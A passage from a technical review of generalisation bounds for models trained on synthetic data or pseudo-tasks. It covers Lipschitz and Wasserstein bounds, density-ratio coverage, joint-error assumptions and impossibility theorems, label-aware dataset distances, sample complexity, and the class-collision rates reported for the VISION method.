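These figures are upper limits, and the true constants may be far lower. Newhouse and colleagues think their bounds may be loose, partly because the largest activation they saw in the network with the $10^{264}$ bound was only 160. Adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to fool a model, give lower limits. If an alteration of length 0.1 raises the loss by 2, then $L$ is at least 20. For a large transformer, the upper and lower limits differ by hundreds of orders of magnitude.

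Results for smaller networks are more encouraging. Newhouse and colleagues trained two simple image classifiers to about 45% accuracy, one with a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 and the other with a bound of 7,618.8. At a distance of 0.01, and ignoring the loss function's factor, the domain-gap term would be 0.15 for the first and 76 for the second. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to $L$, which training can lower. The group also trained a transformer with a Lipschitz constant below 2 that predicted characters in Shakespeare's text with 60% accuracy.

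Kim and colleagues instead based the attention weights on the distance between tokens, which makes attention Lipschitz even for unbounded inputs, provided that each head uses the same matrix for queries and keys. On a character-level text benchmark, their best model had a test loss of 1.008, against 1.017 for standard attention trained the same way. Scaling each attention layer down until its Lipschitz constant was below 1 raised the loss to 1.029. VISION could use either approach, but Guan and colleagues did not try to constrain $L$.

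The proof of the bound doesn't need a global constant. It compares the loss only at pairs of points that the transport plan matches, so the loss could be very steep elsewhere without invalidating the argument. However, measuring the slope only at the training examples can underestimate the constant the proof does need. In the two-point example, the loss can be flat around 0 and around $\delta$ and rise only in between, so measurements at the data points would give an estimate of zero for $L$.

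### Coverage instead of distance

*When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk, October 2026) gives an answer that depends mainly on whether the synthetic data cover the real data, and much less on how close the two are.

They study binary classification of single examples. Let $Q$ be the distribution of synthetic features and $P$ the distribution of real ones. Both share one labelling rule, so there is no label conflict between them. They measure success by excess error, the amount by which a classifier's error exceeds that of the Bayes classifier, which always picks the more probable label.

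The favourable case is absolute continuity: any set of examples with probability zero under $Q$ also has probability zero under $P$. In other words, nothing happens in reality that the generator never produces. One can then define a density ratio $w(x)$, which says how many times more common examples like $x$ are in reality than in the synthetic data. For any non-negative quantity $g$, such as a classifier's chance of error at $x$,

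$$\mathbb{E}_P[g]=\mathbb{E}_Q[w\,g]\le M\,\mathbb{E}_Q[g],$$

where $M$ is the largest value of $w$. Suppose that no kind of example is more than four times as common in reality as in the synthetic data. A classifier with a synthetic error of 0.01 then has a real error of at most 0.04. This argument uses no distance and no smoothness, and it works even if most of the synthetic data look nothing like the real data.

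Theorem 3 uses the same step to carry a learning rate over from synthetic to real data. When a model is trained and tested on the same distribution, its excess error is at most a constant times $\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\mathcal F}+r_n}$, where $\varepsilon_{\mathcal F}$ measures how well the best model in the class can fit the labels and $r_n$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ with the number of training examples. If $w$ is bounded, training on synthetic data gives the same rate on real data, with a larger constant. If $w$ is unbounded but its average $s$-th power under $Q$ is finite for some $s>1$, the rate is slower. For $s=2$ and $\varepsilon_{\mathcal F}=0$, halving the bound takes 256 times as many examples, compared with 16 times as many when $w$ is bounded.

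To test this, Odunlami and colleagues drew synthetic points from a disk and real points from a ring inside it, then trained small networks on one or the other. Training converged at similar speeds on both. With few examples, results varied much more between runs on synthetic data than between runs on real data, because few synthetic points fell in the ring. They advise people to use many more synthetic examples than they would real ones.

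Absolute continuity can fail easily. Some image generators turn a short random vector into a picture, so their images may lie on a thin surface that contains almost no real photographs. VISION also fails the condition, because the gated vectors it trains on will rarely equal the raw vectors used in testing, except at nodes without neighbours. Guan and colleagues also add random noise to the training inputs. If the noise is continuous, it spreads out the training data, but the finite set of raw vectors still has probability zero under the training distribution.

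### When the real data lie outside the synthetic data

In general, $P$ has two parts: one that $Q$ covers and one that lies on a set where $Q$ has probability zero. The second is the singular part. Theorem 4 considers a classifier that follows the Bayes classifier on the covered part and does the exact opposite on the singular part. If the class contains a model that matches this classifier except with probability $\varepsilon$ under both $P$ and $Q$, then

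- its excess error on synthetic data is at most $\varepsilon$, and
- on the singular part, it is within $\varepsilon$ of being as wrong as any classifier could be.

The proof flips a good classifier's predictions on a set that the generator never reaches. This doesn't change the synthetic error, so no amount of synthetic data can distinguish the good classifier from the flipped one. If the generator misses a fifth of the real examples and the labels are certain, a model with almost no synthetic error can still have a real error of 0.2. If it misses all of them, then by Corollary 5 the real error can be as high as $1-\mathrm{err}_P(y^*)-\varepsilon$, where $\mathrm{err}_P(y^*)$ is the error of the Bayes classifier. If the labels are certain, this is almost 1.

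A small distance between source and target does not guarantee a low target error. In the earlier example of 100 evenly spaced source points and target points shifted by 0.005, a sufficiently flexible classifier can be right on every source point and wrong on every target point, although $W_1$ is only 0.005. Its loss then has to climb from 0 to 1 within 0.005, so $L$ is at least 200 and $L\,W_1$ is at least 1. The Wasserstein bound still holds, but it is vacuous.

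The example also shows that singularity alone is weak evidence of a problem. Rounding real measurements made the KL divergence infinite, and it also makes them singular to continuous synthetic ones, but it would change the predictions of few models. The risk depends on whether a model can change its answer over such a short distance.

### What a Lipschitz condition restores

Theorem 7 rules out such abrupt changes. Write $f(x)$ for the model's score, which is positive when it predicts label 1, and $f^*(x)$ for the true log-odds of label 1. Suppose that $f$ is $L_f$-Lipschitz, $f^*$ is $L^*$-Lipschitz, and no label is ever completely certain. Around each point $x$ that the generator can produce and that the model classifies as the Bayes classifier would, draw a ball of radius

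$$r(x)=\min\left\{\frac{|f(x)|}{L_f},\ \frac{|f^*(x)|}{L^*}\right\}.$$

Within this ball, neither score can change sign, so the model and the Bayes classifier still agree. The model's excess error on real data is therefore at most the probability that a real example falls outside all the balls. If $f(x)=3$, $L_f=10$, $f^*(x)=2$ and $L^*=4$, the radius is 0.3, the smaller of $3/10$ and $2/4$. If 8% of real examples fall outside every ball, the excess error is at most 0.08, even when no real example coincides with a synthetic one.

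This treats outliers more sensibly than $W_1$ does. The 1% of real tables in grams instead of kilograms, which added 10 to the Wasserstein distance, would add at most 0.01 here. But nobody can calculate the radius without knowing the true log-odds and how fast they change. The balls also shrink to nothing near the boundary between the classes, where mistakes are most likely.

Odunlami and colleagues also prove a bound with a Wasserstein distance in it, Theorem 12. Up to a constant, the excess error is at most

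$$\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\mathcal F}+r_n+L\,W_1(P,Q)},\qquad L=L_f+(B+F)L_p,$$

where $B$ and $F$ are the largest sizes that the model's score and the true log-odds can take, and $L_p$ is the Lipschitz constant of the label probabilities. The square root comes from converting a bound on the Kullback–Leibler divergence into a bound on error, and it makes the requirements severe. Suppose the true probabilities stay between 0.05 and 0.95, the model's score has the same range as the true log-odds, and $L_f=L_p=1$. Then $L$ is about 6.9. With the constants from the proof, keeping the distance's contribution below 0.1 requires a $W_1$ of about 0.0007 or less. Making the model smoother lowers $L$ but raises $\varepsilon_{\mathcal F}$, because a smoother model fits the labels less well. Odunlami and colleagues recommend Theorem 7 over this one in practice.

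### Tests on shifted disks and generated images

The direction of a shift can matter more than its size. Odunlami and colleagues started with identical real and synthetic disks, with a straight boundary separating the two classes, and then slid the synthetic disk away. Sliding it a given distance produces the same $W_1$ in every direction. Sliding it across the boundary removed one class from the training data, and the error on real data rose steeply to chance. Near a shift of 0.225, the best training runs still matched the Bayes classifier, while the worst did no better than chance. When they slid the disk along the boundary, the median error stayed well below chance even after the disks no longer overlapped.

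A realistic test used 10,400 ImageNet photographs of four kinds of big cat and four kinds of bear. A vision-language model wrote a caption for each photograph, and four image generators made pictures from the captions. Three generators recreated the whole set, and the fourth, which was slower, made 1,000 images, for a total of 32,200 generated images.

The first question was whether the generated images cover the real ones. Two distributions are completely singular exactly when some classifier can tell them apart without error. A network trained to tell real images from generated ones was almost perfectly accurate for all four generators, although many of the generated images look photorealistic to people.

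Odunlami and colleagues then deliberately trained a bad classifier, using generated images with correct labels and real images with swapped labels. Its error was up to 0.5% on generated images and 99.25% on real ones, so testing it only on generated images would have made it look excellent.

They take these two results as evidence that the real and generated images mostly lie on separate sets, but the results are also compatible with a little overlap. If one generated image in 1,000 were indistinguishable from a photograph, a detector could still be 99.95% accurate. The density ratio $M$ would then be 1,000, so Theorem 3 would apply but would guarantee almost nothing. If both kinds of image share a labelling rule, the real error is at most $M$ times the synthetic error, so the bad classifier's errors imply that $M$ is at least $0.9925/0.005$, or about 200. For a classifier with a synthetic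 error of 1%, a ratio of 200 only bounds the real error at 200%, which is no more useful than the bound from an infinite ratio.

### Why ordinary training does better

The bad classifier had to be trained on real images with wrong labels, and Odunlami and colleagues say that ordinary training would almost certainly never produce it. To see what ordinary training does produce, they trained 90 networks from 14 families, including convolutional networks, transformers and simple multilayer networks, on generated images alone. Within each generator, networks with lower error on generated images tended to have lower error on real ones. The relation was nearly linear, with the highest $r^2$, 0.92, for the generator Qwen-Image.

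That makes synthetic error useful for choosing between networks, but not as an estimate of real error, because a correlation doesn't measure the size of the gap between the two. If every network's real error were twice its synthetic error plus 0.1, $r^2$ would be 1, but a network with a synthetic error of 0.05 would be wrong on a fifth of real images.

The theorems are compatible with the results from the 90 networks. Theorem 4 proves that a bad classifier exists among those with low synthetic error, but not which of these classifiers training will find. That depends on the architecture, the starting weights and the optimiser, because the synthetic data do not determine it. In these experiments, training tended to produce classifiers that treat a generated leopard and a photographed leopard alike. The attention measurements are consistent with this explanation, since the local constant grew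 more slowly on ordinary text than on inputs chosen to make it large.

Nobody has yet explained why this happens. Smoothness is an obvious candidate, but the available bounds for trained transformers are much too large to account for it, and Odunlami and colleagues did not measure the Lipschitz constants of their 90 networks. They connect the question to the older puzzle of why neural networks generalise so much better than worst-case theory predicts. They recommend testing on real data, since the same training procedure can succeed on one run and fail on the next, as happened with the sliding disks.

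## The labelling assumption: what a distance between features leaves out

A model can fail on real tasks even if its loss is smooth and the pseudo-tasks' features exactly match those of the real tasks. The pseudo-tasks also have to group points as the real tasks do, and comparing unlabelled features cannot test this.

### Same features, different groups

Each of the botanist's photographs has one of two backgrounds and shows one of two species, and background and species are independent. Pseudo-tasks group the photographs by background and real tasks group them by species, with the classes in each task numbered at random. Both distances between unlabelled features are still 0.

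A model that compares only backgrounds gives each query the label of the class whose support photographs best match the query's background, and guesses if there is a tie. It is always right on pseudo-tasks but right only 50% of the time on real tasks, where the background is independent of the label. A bound that uses a distance between features would cap its real error at $0+L\times0=0$, when the true value is 0.5. A smoother model would not help, because $L$ is multiplied by a distance of zero.

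Swapping the names of the classes, however, does no harm to a meta-trained model, as long as pseudo-tasks and real tasks agree on which points belong together. Suppose that real tasks also grouped photographs by background, but used "class 1" for the background that pseudo-tasks call "class 2". An ordinary classifier with fixed labels would get every real example wrong, and the joint error $\lambda$ would be 1, because any answer that is right in the source is wrong in the target. A meta-trained model gets the names from the support set, so it would still make no mistakes. This is why VISION renumbers the classes from 0 in every task.

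### What a small joint error asserts

In the theorem for VISION, $\lambda$ is "assumed small". For tasks, this means that at least one model in the class labels queries accurately in both pseudo-tasks and real tasks. The assumption does not guarantee that training on pseudo-tasks will find such a model.

In the photograph example, such a model exists. It checks whether background or species separates the classes in the support set, and uses that attribute for the queries. It can go wrong only when both attributes separate them. With $K$ support photographs per class, the irrelevant attribute also separates the classes with probability $2\times2^{-2K}$. When that happens, half of the queries have different labels under the two groupings, so any answer to them is wrong in one of the two kinds of task. The lowest possible sum of errors is therefore

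$$\lambda=\tfrac12\times2\times2^{-2K}=4^{-K}.$$

The joint error $\lambda$ is 0.25 for one photograph per class and about 0.001 for five. With five, the model that compares backgrounds still has a real error of 0.5, but adding $\lambda$ to a distance between features would give an upper bound of about 0.001 on that error.

This does not contradict the earlier bounds with $\lambda$. They compare the distributions of a model's whole input, which in a task includes the labelled support set. With five photographs per class, 99.8% of real support sets are separated by species and not by background. No pseudo-task has such a support set, so the pseudo-tasks do not cover the real ones. This gap appears only when the labels are included. A PFN has the same problem if its simulator never produces the labelling rules found in real tables.

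Even an upper limit on $\lambda$ takes labels from real tasks. Any model $f$ in the class gives one, because

$$\lambda\le R_{\text{pseudo}}(f)+R_{\text{real}}(f).$$

VISION's error on 2-way 5-shot tasks from Cora is about 0.14, so $\lambda$ for those tasks is at most about 0.14 plus VISION's error on pseudo-tasks, which Guan and colleagues do not report. However, with labelled queries from about 600 independent real tasks, one could show without the bound, at 95% confidence, that a model's error on real tasks is no more than 0.05 above its measured average.

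$\lambda$ also depends on the learned features, not only on the data. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) proves that if the class proportions differ between source and target, training the features to match can raise the joint error.

### The impossibility theorems

A better algorithm might seem able to manage without a small $\lambda$, perhaps by making use of unlabelled target data. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved that this is impossible in general. In their setting, labels are 0 or 1, and an algorithm receives labelled source examples and unlabelled target examples, as many of each as it likes. They consider three assumptions:

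- **Covariate shift.** Source and target have the same labelling rule.
- **Small divergence.** The divergence $d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ between their features is small.
- **Small joint error.** Some model in the class does well on both.

The bound from the same year adds divergence and joint error to the source error, so learning can succeed when both are small. Covariate shift with only small divergence, or with only small joint error, is not enough. In either case, for any algorithm and any sample sizes, some labelling rule satisfies both assumptions but gives the algorithm a target error of at least one half, with probability at least one half.

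To see why small divergence needs a small $\lambda$, take the 100 evenly spaced source points and the target points shifted right by 0.005. Let every source label be 0, and let each model output 1 above some threshold and 0 below it. The divergence term is only 0.01. Now consider two possibilities for the target: all its labels are 0, or all its labels are 1. Both are consistent with covariate shift, because source and target share no points, so one rule can label them differently. If the target labels are 0, $\lambda$ is 0. If they are 1, $\lambda$ is 0.99. The algorithm receives the same data either way, and whatever model it produces, its errors in the two cases add up to 1. It must therefore do no better than guessing in at least one of them. The theorem extends this to any class of finite VC dimension on an infinite set of inputs. (The VC dimension is the largest number of points that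 a class can label in every possible way.)

The other theorem covers a small $\lambda$ with a large divergence. Suppose the source is uniform on $[0,1]$, with label 0 between 0.05 and 0.15 and label 1 elsewhere, and the whole target lies in $[0,0.05]$. If the target labels are all 1, a model that always outputs 1 has a source error of 0.10 and no target error. If they are all 0, a threshold model that outputs 1 only above 0.15 has a source error of 0.05 and no target error. So $\lambda$ is at most 0.10 in both cases, but the algorithm cannot distinguish them. The proof preserves covariate shift by interleaving source and target points in $[0,0.05]$ so that they never coincide. The theorem requires some part of the input space on which the models in the class produce more than two different regions of label 1, each nested inside the next, as threshold models do.

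The same example shows the danger of giving more weight to source examples that resemble the target. Ordinary training chooses the threshold at 0.15 because that threshold has the lowest source error. This choice is right if the target labels are 0 and completely wrong if they are 1. Reweighting concentrates on the source points in $[0,0.05]$, which have label 1, so it succeeds only if the target labels are 1.

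These are worst-case results, and further assumptions can rule out the bad cases. In the interleaved example, labels that differ between source and target would have to jump from 0 to 1 over a distance of 0.005, but a labelling rule with a Lipschitz constant of 10 could change by at most 0.05. Smoothness does not help with the photographs, where identical features belong to different groups. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, found that even with very strong assumptions about how source and target are related, the number of examples required can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. However, most of those examples can be unlabelled target data.

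The theorems apply to two-class tasks if we treat a labelled support set and one query as a single input. A labelled target example is then a real task whose query label is known. Models trained only on pseudo-tasks have no such examples. The support labels that a user supplies later are part of the input, so they do not remove the problem. A model trained on suitable tasks can still learn to use them.

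### Class collisions in VISION's pseudo-tasks

Two of VISION's random anchors collide when they belong to the same true class. The pseudo-task then trains the model to separate papers that a real task would put together. Guan and colleagues measured how often this happens by simulating 10,000 draws of anchors for each graph and counting the distinct true classes in each draw. A 2-way draw contains either one class or two, so the collision rate is 2 minus the average count. The average was 1.63 on Cora, so 37% of draws collided, and 1.50 on CiteSeer, so 50% did.

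Those rates are much higher than the paper's formula predicts. With $C$ equally common classes, two anchors collide with probability $1/C$, which is 14% for Cora's seven topics and 17% for CiteSeer's six. Guan and colleagues give the Cora calculation in the same appendix as the simulated count but do not comment on the difference.

The likely cause is that the simulation drew anchors only from the training classes. Cora has three of these and CiteSeer has two, which would give collision rates of 33% and 50%. The paper does not say this, but the results for all six graphs fit. With $N$ anchors and $C$ equally common classes, the expected number of distinct classes is $C\,(1-(1-1/C)^N)$:

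| Graph | Anchors per task | Expected, all classes | Expected, training classes only | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2 | 1.86 | 1.67 | 1.63 |
| CiteSeer | 2 | 1.83 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Cora-ML | 2 | 1.86 | 1.67 | 1.66 |
| CoraFull | 5 | 4.86 | 4.76 | 4.64 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 5 | 4.76 | 4.52 | 4.19 |
| Coauthor-CS | 5 | 4.38 | 3.36 | 3.25 |

On every graph, the reported number is closer to the prediction for training classes. It is never above that prediction, as we would expect, because unequal class sizes make collisions more common. Unequal class sizes across the whole graph could explain the results on their own, but only if they were extreme. For a collision rate of 50%, at least half of CiteSeer's papers would have to be on one topic.

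If this explanation is right, there are two possibilities. The simulation may have used a smaller set of nodes than the real generator, in which case the true collision rates are lower than reported. Or the generator itself may draw only from the training classes, in which case the paper is wrong to say that it samples from the whole graph.

Even a rate of 37% need not make the error on real tasks much larger than the error on pseudo-tasks. If the other 63% of pseudo-tasks had the same distribution as real tasks, no kind of task would be more than $1/0.63$, or about 1.6, times as common in reality as in training. By the density-ratio argument, a pseudo-task error of 0.05 would then guarantee a real error of at most 0.08. On CiteSeer, the ratio would be 2 instead of 1.6.

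The assumption about the other 63% is the weak point. Two anchors from different topics can still have nearest neighbours from the wrong topics, so papers on one topic end up in both groups. The collision rate does not count these mistakes, and Guan and colleagues do not report how often an anchor's nearest neighbours share its topic. In the photograph example, the anchors could show different species in every pseudo-task, with no collisions, and the photographs would still be grouped by background.

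### Are collisions useful noise?

Guan and colleagues argue that occasional collisions act as label noise, which makes the tasks harder and could make the model more robust. They did not train a version of VISION without collisions to test this.

The closest evidence comes from a different team, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2025). In *Is Meta-Learning Out?*, they trained networks on data with 0%, 15% or 30% label noise and tested them on 5-way 1-shot tasks. They compared whole-class training, which teaches a network to tell all the training classes apart at once, with two meta-learning methods, MAML and ANIL. MAML learns starting weights from which a few steps of gradient descent can solve a new task. ANIL is similar but adapts only the last layer.

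| Test tasks | Training method | No noise | 15% noise | 30% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot | Whole-class | 94.51% | 82.44% | 64.65% |
| Omniglot | MAML | 94.46% | 91.58% | 80.72% |
| Omniglot | ANIL | 94.35% | 91.72% | 80.59% |
| Mini-ImageNet | Whole-class | 47.04% | 38.92% | 29.68% |
| Mini-ImageNet | MAML | 46.81% | 41.63% | 37.51% |
| Mini-ImageNet | ANIL | 46.77% | 41.69% | 37.45% |

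Meta-learning tolerated noise much better. On Omniglot, 30% noise lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points for MAML and about 30 for whole-class training. Guan, Liu and colleagues also measured how much each layer's features changed from one training epoch to the next. Noisy labels made every layer of the whole-class network less stable, but in the meta-learned networks they mostly affected the last layer.

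More noise still lowered accuracy for every method on both datasets. Guan, Liu and colleagues included a mechanism in their own unsupervised method, MINO, to limit the influence of noisy tasks on training.

The comparison with VISION is imperfect because VISION does not take gradient steps on each task, so it may respond to noise differently. Collisions are also less disruptive than random mislabelling in one respect. A wrong label on a support example can contradict the labels of similar queries, whereas the two groups in a collision may reflect a real division within a topic, such as theoretical and applied papers. Learning to find such divisions could be useful practice, but it could also teach the model to rely on differences that don't matter in real tasks.

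VISION's results show no sign of a benefit from collisions. Its average lead over the best baseline, across the three settings for each graph, was 3.6 percentage points on Cora-ML, 2.4 on Cora and 1.5 on CiteSeer, where the reported collision rates were 34%, 37% and 50% respectively. The lead shrinks as collisions become more common, but three graphs that differ in many other ways are weak evidence. A direct test would use the true labels to reject colliding anchors, retrain the model and compare its accuracy on real tasks.

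### Distances that include the labels

A distance that includes labels could detect a mismatch in grouping, but it requires a way to compare labels from different datasets. If both datasets use the same label names, the distance can add a fixed penalty when two labels differ. For tasks, this penalises harmless changes of name. If a real task had the same groups as a pseudo-task but with the names swapped, a penalty of 1 would put the two tasks at a distance of 1, although a meta-trained model would do equally well on both.

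Alvarez-Melis and Fusi (2020), in *Geometric Dataset Distances via Optimal Transport*, avoid this by representing each label by the features of the examples that have it. Let $\alpha_y$ be the distribution of features in class $y$. In its simplest form, their distance between two labelled examples is

$$d\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)=\rho(x,x')+W_1(\alpha_y,\alpha_{y'}).$$

Alvarez-Melis and Fusi define the optimal transport dataset distance (OTDD) as the smallest average distance needed to move the examples of one dataset onto those of the other, with each move measured as above.

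OTDD separates the pseudo-task from the real task in the photograph example, although their unlabelled features are identical. Each photograph can be written as a pair (background, species). The class with background 0 contains $(0,0)$ and $(0,1)$ in equal numbers, and the class with species 0 contains $(0,0)$ and $(1,0)$ in equal numbers. Turning one class into the other means moving half of its photographs from $(0,1)$ to $(1,0)$, a distance of $\sqrt2$, so the classes are about 0.71 apart. The same is true of every other pairing of a background class with a species class, so OTDD between the two tasks is also about 0.71. If the two tasks group the photographs identically and differ only in class names, OTDD is 0. OTDD is therefore a candidate for the task distance $D$ in inequality (4), for models whose accuracy does not depend on class names. The bound would still need a Lipschitz constant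 with respect to OTDD.

In experiments on images and text, Alvarez-Melis and Fusi found that OTDD correlated strongly with how much pretraining on one dataset helped with another. For example, cropping the handwritten digits in MNIST brought them closer to those in another collection, USPS, and improved transfer, while most rotations did the opposite. The distance requires no model training, so it can help people choose training data in advance.

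OTDD requires labels in both datasets, however. The generator supplies them for pseudo-tasks, but for real tasks someone must provide enough labelled examples to estimate the feature distribution of each class. A 1-shot support set has only one example per class. In half of the 1-shot real tasks in the photograph example, the two support photographs differ in both background and species. These support sets look exactly like one from a pseudo-task, so OTDD between the real and pseudo-task support sets can be 0. Faster versions have the same requirement. *Lightspeed Geometric Dataset Distance via Sliced Optimal Transport* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) cuts the computing time to nearly linear in the number of examples, but it also summarises each label by the features of its class.

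Even with enough labels, a label-aware distance does not remove the labelling assumption from every bound. Just, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *LAVA*, use a distance like OTDD to bound a model's loss on a validation set:

$$\text{validation loss}\le\text{training loss}+k\epsilon\,W_{\mathcal C}+O(kM).$$

Here $W_{\mathcal C}$ is the label-aware distance, $k$ and $\epsilon$ are the Lipschitz constants of the loss and the model, and $M$ is the largest value that the model's output or the labels can take. The last term allows for disagreement between the training and validation labels. According to Just and colleagues, this term is small if the two labelling functions usually give the same label to examples with similar features. In the photograph example, the two functions disagree on half of the photographs, even for identical features, so the bound gives no useful guarantee.

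Labels play a similar part in a recent bound for classifying the nodes of a graph. *Transductive Generalization for GNNs via Optimal Transport* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measures the distance between training and test nodes separately for each class and multiplies it by the steepest slope of the classifier's margin, which is how far the correct class's score exceeds the highest other score. In experiments on nine datasets, the bound closely tracked the gap between training and test error. Calculating the distances for each class requires the test labels, but the paper also derives a version that compares all training nodes with all test nodes and doesn't need those labels. Its training and test nodes have the same classes because they come from a random split of one labelled graph, whereas VISION's pseudo-classes are not guaranteed to match the test classes.

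## Measuring the distance between pseudo-tasks and real tasks

Estimating the domain-gap term requires estimating $W_1$ from samples and multiplying it by a Lipschitz constant for the same features. The usual way to estimate $W_1$ is to take $n$ examples from each distribution, pair them across the two distributions to minimise the total distance within pairs, and average those distances.

The data needed from real tasks depend on which distance is measured. Unlabelled examples are enough to measure the distance between pooled features. Inequality (4) uses the distance between labelled tasks, so each data point is a whole real task with labelled queries. A collection of 1,000 real tasks with 25 photographs each gives 25,000 data points for the pooled distance but only 1,000 for the task distance. Anyone who has labelled real tasks can also test the model on them directly.

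For VISION, the pooled distance can be computed almost exactly, because the pseudo-tasks and real tasks use papers from the same graph and both feature distributions therefore cover finite lists of papers. A linear programme would calculate it from the papers in Cora's two test topics and enough runs of the generator to show how often it picks each paper. The distance would still ignore how each task groups the papers.

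### How many samples the distance needs

Most applications have only a sample of the real data. Shen and colleagues quote a 2007 theorem by Bolley, Guillin and Villani on how well a sample represents its source. Let $\hat P_N$ be the distribution that gives weight $1/N$ to each of $N$ independent examples from $P$. If $P$ has $d$ dimensions and light enough tails, then

$$\Pr\left[W_1(P,\hat P_N)>\varepsilon\right]\le\exp\left(-\tfrac{c}{2}N\varepsilon^2\right)\quad\text{whenever}\quad N\ge N_0\max\left(\varepsilon^{-(d+2)},1\right),$$

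where $c$ and $N_0$ depend on the distribution and the dimension. The exponential alone looks undemanding. With $c=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, it falls below 0.05 at about 600 examples. The condition on the right is far stricter. In ten dimensions it requires $0.1^{-12}=10^{12}$ examples, multiplied by the unknown constant $N_0$.

Weed and Bach (2017), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, start from Dudley's classical finding that if $P$ has a density on a bounded region of $d$ dimensions, with $d > 2$, the average of $W_1(P,\hat P_n)$ shrinks at exactly the rate $n^{-1/d}$.

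| Dimensions | Examples for $\varepsilon=0.1$, condition quoted by Shen and colleagues | Examples for $\varepsilon=0.1$, rate $n^{-1/d}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | $10^{6}$ | $10^{4}$ |
| 10 | $10^{12}$ | $10^{10}$ |
| 50 | $10^{52}$ | $10^{50}$ |

These figures ignore constants, but in ten dimensions a constant of 2 in front of $n^{-1/d}$ would multiply the number of examples required by $2^{10}$, or 1,024. Choosing the examples more cleverly would not improve the rate, because the lower limit applies to any $n$ points.

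The figures are also worst-case requirements. Weed and Bach prove that the rate depends on the intrinsic dimension of the data, which is roughly the number of directions in which the data vary. Images with thousands of pixels that vary in only four ways follow the row for four dimensions. Clustered data can converge even faster while $n$ is small. If the features lie in five clusters of radius 0.004 in a space of diameter 1, one of Weed and Bach's results shows that 72,000 examples bring the average of $W_1(P,\hat P_n)$ down to 0.1 or less in any number of dimensions. The slow rate returns only when $n$ is large enough for the shape inside each cluster to matter. *Minimax Distribution Estimation in Wasserstein Distance* (2018) also finds that convergence is often much faster for small samples than for large ones, and notes that such rates carry over to estimates of the distance between two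 distributions.

### An estimate that is usually too high

A bound needs only an upper limit on $W_1$, and this takes far fewer examples than an accurate estimate. On samples, the 1-Lipschitz function in the duality formula can also exploit accidents of sampling, so

$$W_1(P,Q)\le\mathbb{E}\left[W_1(\hat P_n,\hat Q_n)\right].$$

The estimate is therefore too high on average. It also varies little from sample to sample. If no two examples are more than $B$ apart, replacing one example changes the estimate by at most $B/n$, and a standard concentration inequality gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

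$$W_1(P,Q)\le W_1(\hat P_n,\hat Q_n)+B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

For $B=1$ and $n=10{,}000$, the last term is 0.017 at 95% confidence, whatever the dimension. In high dimensions, the upper limit on $W_1$ is still valid but loose. For example, if pseudo-data and real data had the same ten-dimensional distribution, the true $W_1$ would be 0, but the estimate from 10,000 examples would be around 0.4, taking the constant in the rate as 1. Adding the last term would give an upper limit of about 0.42.

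The same argument repairs a step in Shen and colleagues' paper. Their bound with sampled data adds an error of order $N^{-1/2}$ to the measured distance. To derive it, they claim that each sample lies within about $N^{-1/2}$ of its own distribution, which contradicts the $n^{-1/d}$ rate when $d$ is above 2. They use the 2007 theorem without meeting its condition on $N$, and the stated condition has the failure probability $\delta$ instead of the accuracy $\varepsilon$. But the bound needs only a one-sided limit on $W_1(P,Q)$, and the argument above gives one of order $N^{-1/2}$ for bounded features.

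### Cheaper distances

**Sliced transport** projects the data onto many random lines, computes $W_1$ along each line by sorting, and averages the results. For bounded data, its sampling error shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$ in any dimension. However, projection never increases the distance between points, so the sliced distance is never larger than $W_1$ and can be much smaller. In a 256-dimensional space like VISION's, shifting every point by 1 gives a $W_1$ of 1 but a sliced distance of about 0.05. Multiplying $L$ by the sliced distance instead of $W_1$ could therefore make the domain-gap term 20 times too small.

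**Entropic transport** adds a penalty for transport plans that differ from pairing points independently:

$$W_\beta(P,Q)=\inf_{\pi}\left\{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\rho(x,x')\right]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,P\otimes Q)\right\}.$$

Here $P\otimes Q$ is the independent pairing and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty makes the best plan unique and quicker to find. Because the penalty is never negative, $W_\beta$ is at least $W_1$, so the bound still holds when $W_\beta$ replaces $W_1$. It becomes looser, however, even when the distributions are identical. If both put half their probability at 0 and half at 1, $W_\beta$ is 0.069 for $\beta=0.1$.

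Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, use this distance to build a bound that is designed to be calculated from samples. They find that the usual estimate of $W_\beta$ is too high in high dimensions, and they provide a corrected estimate with its own error guarantee. Their bound also has a separate term that compares the labels of each pair of points matched by the transport plan. Earlier bounds compare the two labelling rules at the same input, which is meaningless where only one distribution has data. Suppose two ordinary classification datasets contain the same photographs, one labelled by background and the other by species. With $\beta=0$, the plan matches each photograph to itself, so the feature distance is 0 and the label term is 0.5. Calculating the label term requires labelled target data, and the bound still requires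 Lipschitz constants for the model and the loss.

**Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD)** uses a chosen kernel to compare how similar examples are within each dataset and across the two. Breitholtz and Johansson use it in one of their four bounds. For a kernel with values between 0 and 1, 10,000 examples from each side and $\delta=0.05$, the allowance for sampling error is 0.08, whatever the data's dimension. However, the bound assumes that the model's expected loss belongs to a limited class of functions defined by the kernel. Breitholtz and Johansson say that this assumption cannot be tested when source and target do not overlap, and compare it to assuming a small joint error.

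**A learned critic** estimates $W_1$ with a neural network. Shen and colleagues train one to give source features high scores and target features low scores, and they penalise it when the length of its gradient differs from 1. The estimate is the average source score minus the average target score. A small network may fail to approximate the best 1-Lipschitz function, which makes the estimate too low. The estimate can also be too high, because the penalty discourages steep gradients but doesn't rule them out.

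Another problem is that their critic works on features learned by a separate network. Breitholtz and Johansson warn that source and target may share a labelling rule for the original inputs but not for the learned features. If the network discards the species and keeps the background, photographs of different species against the same background have the same features, and how often each label goes with those features can differ between source and target.

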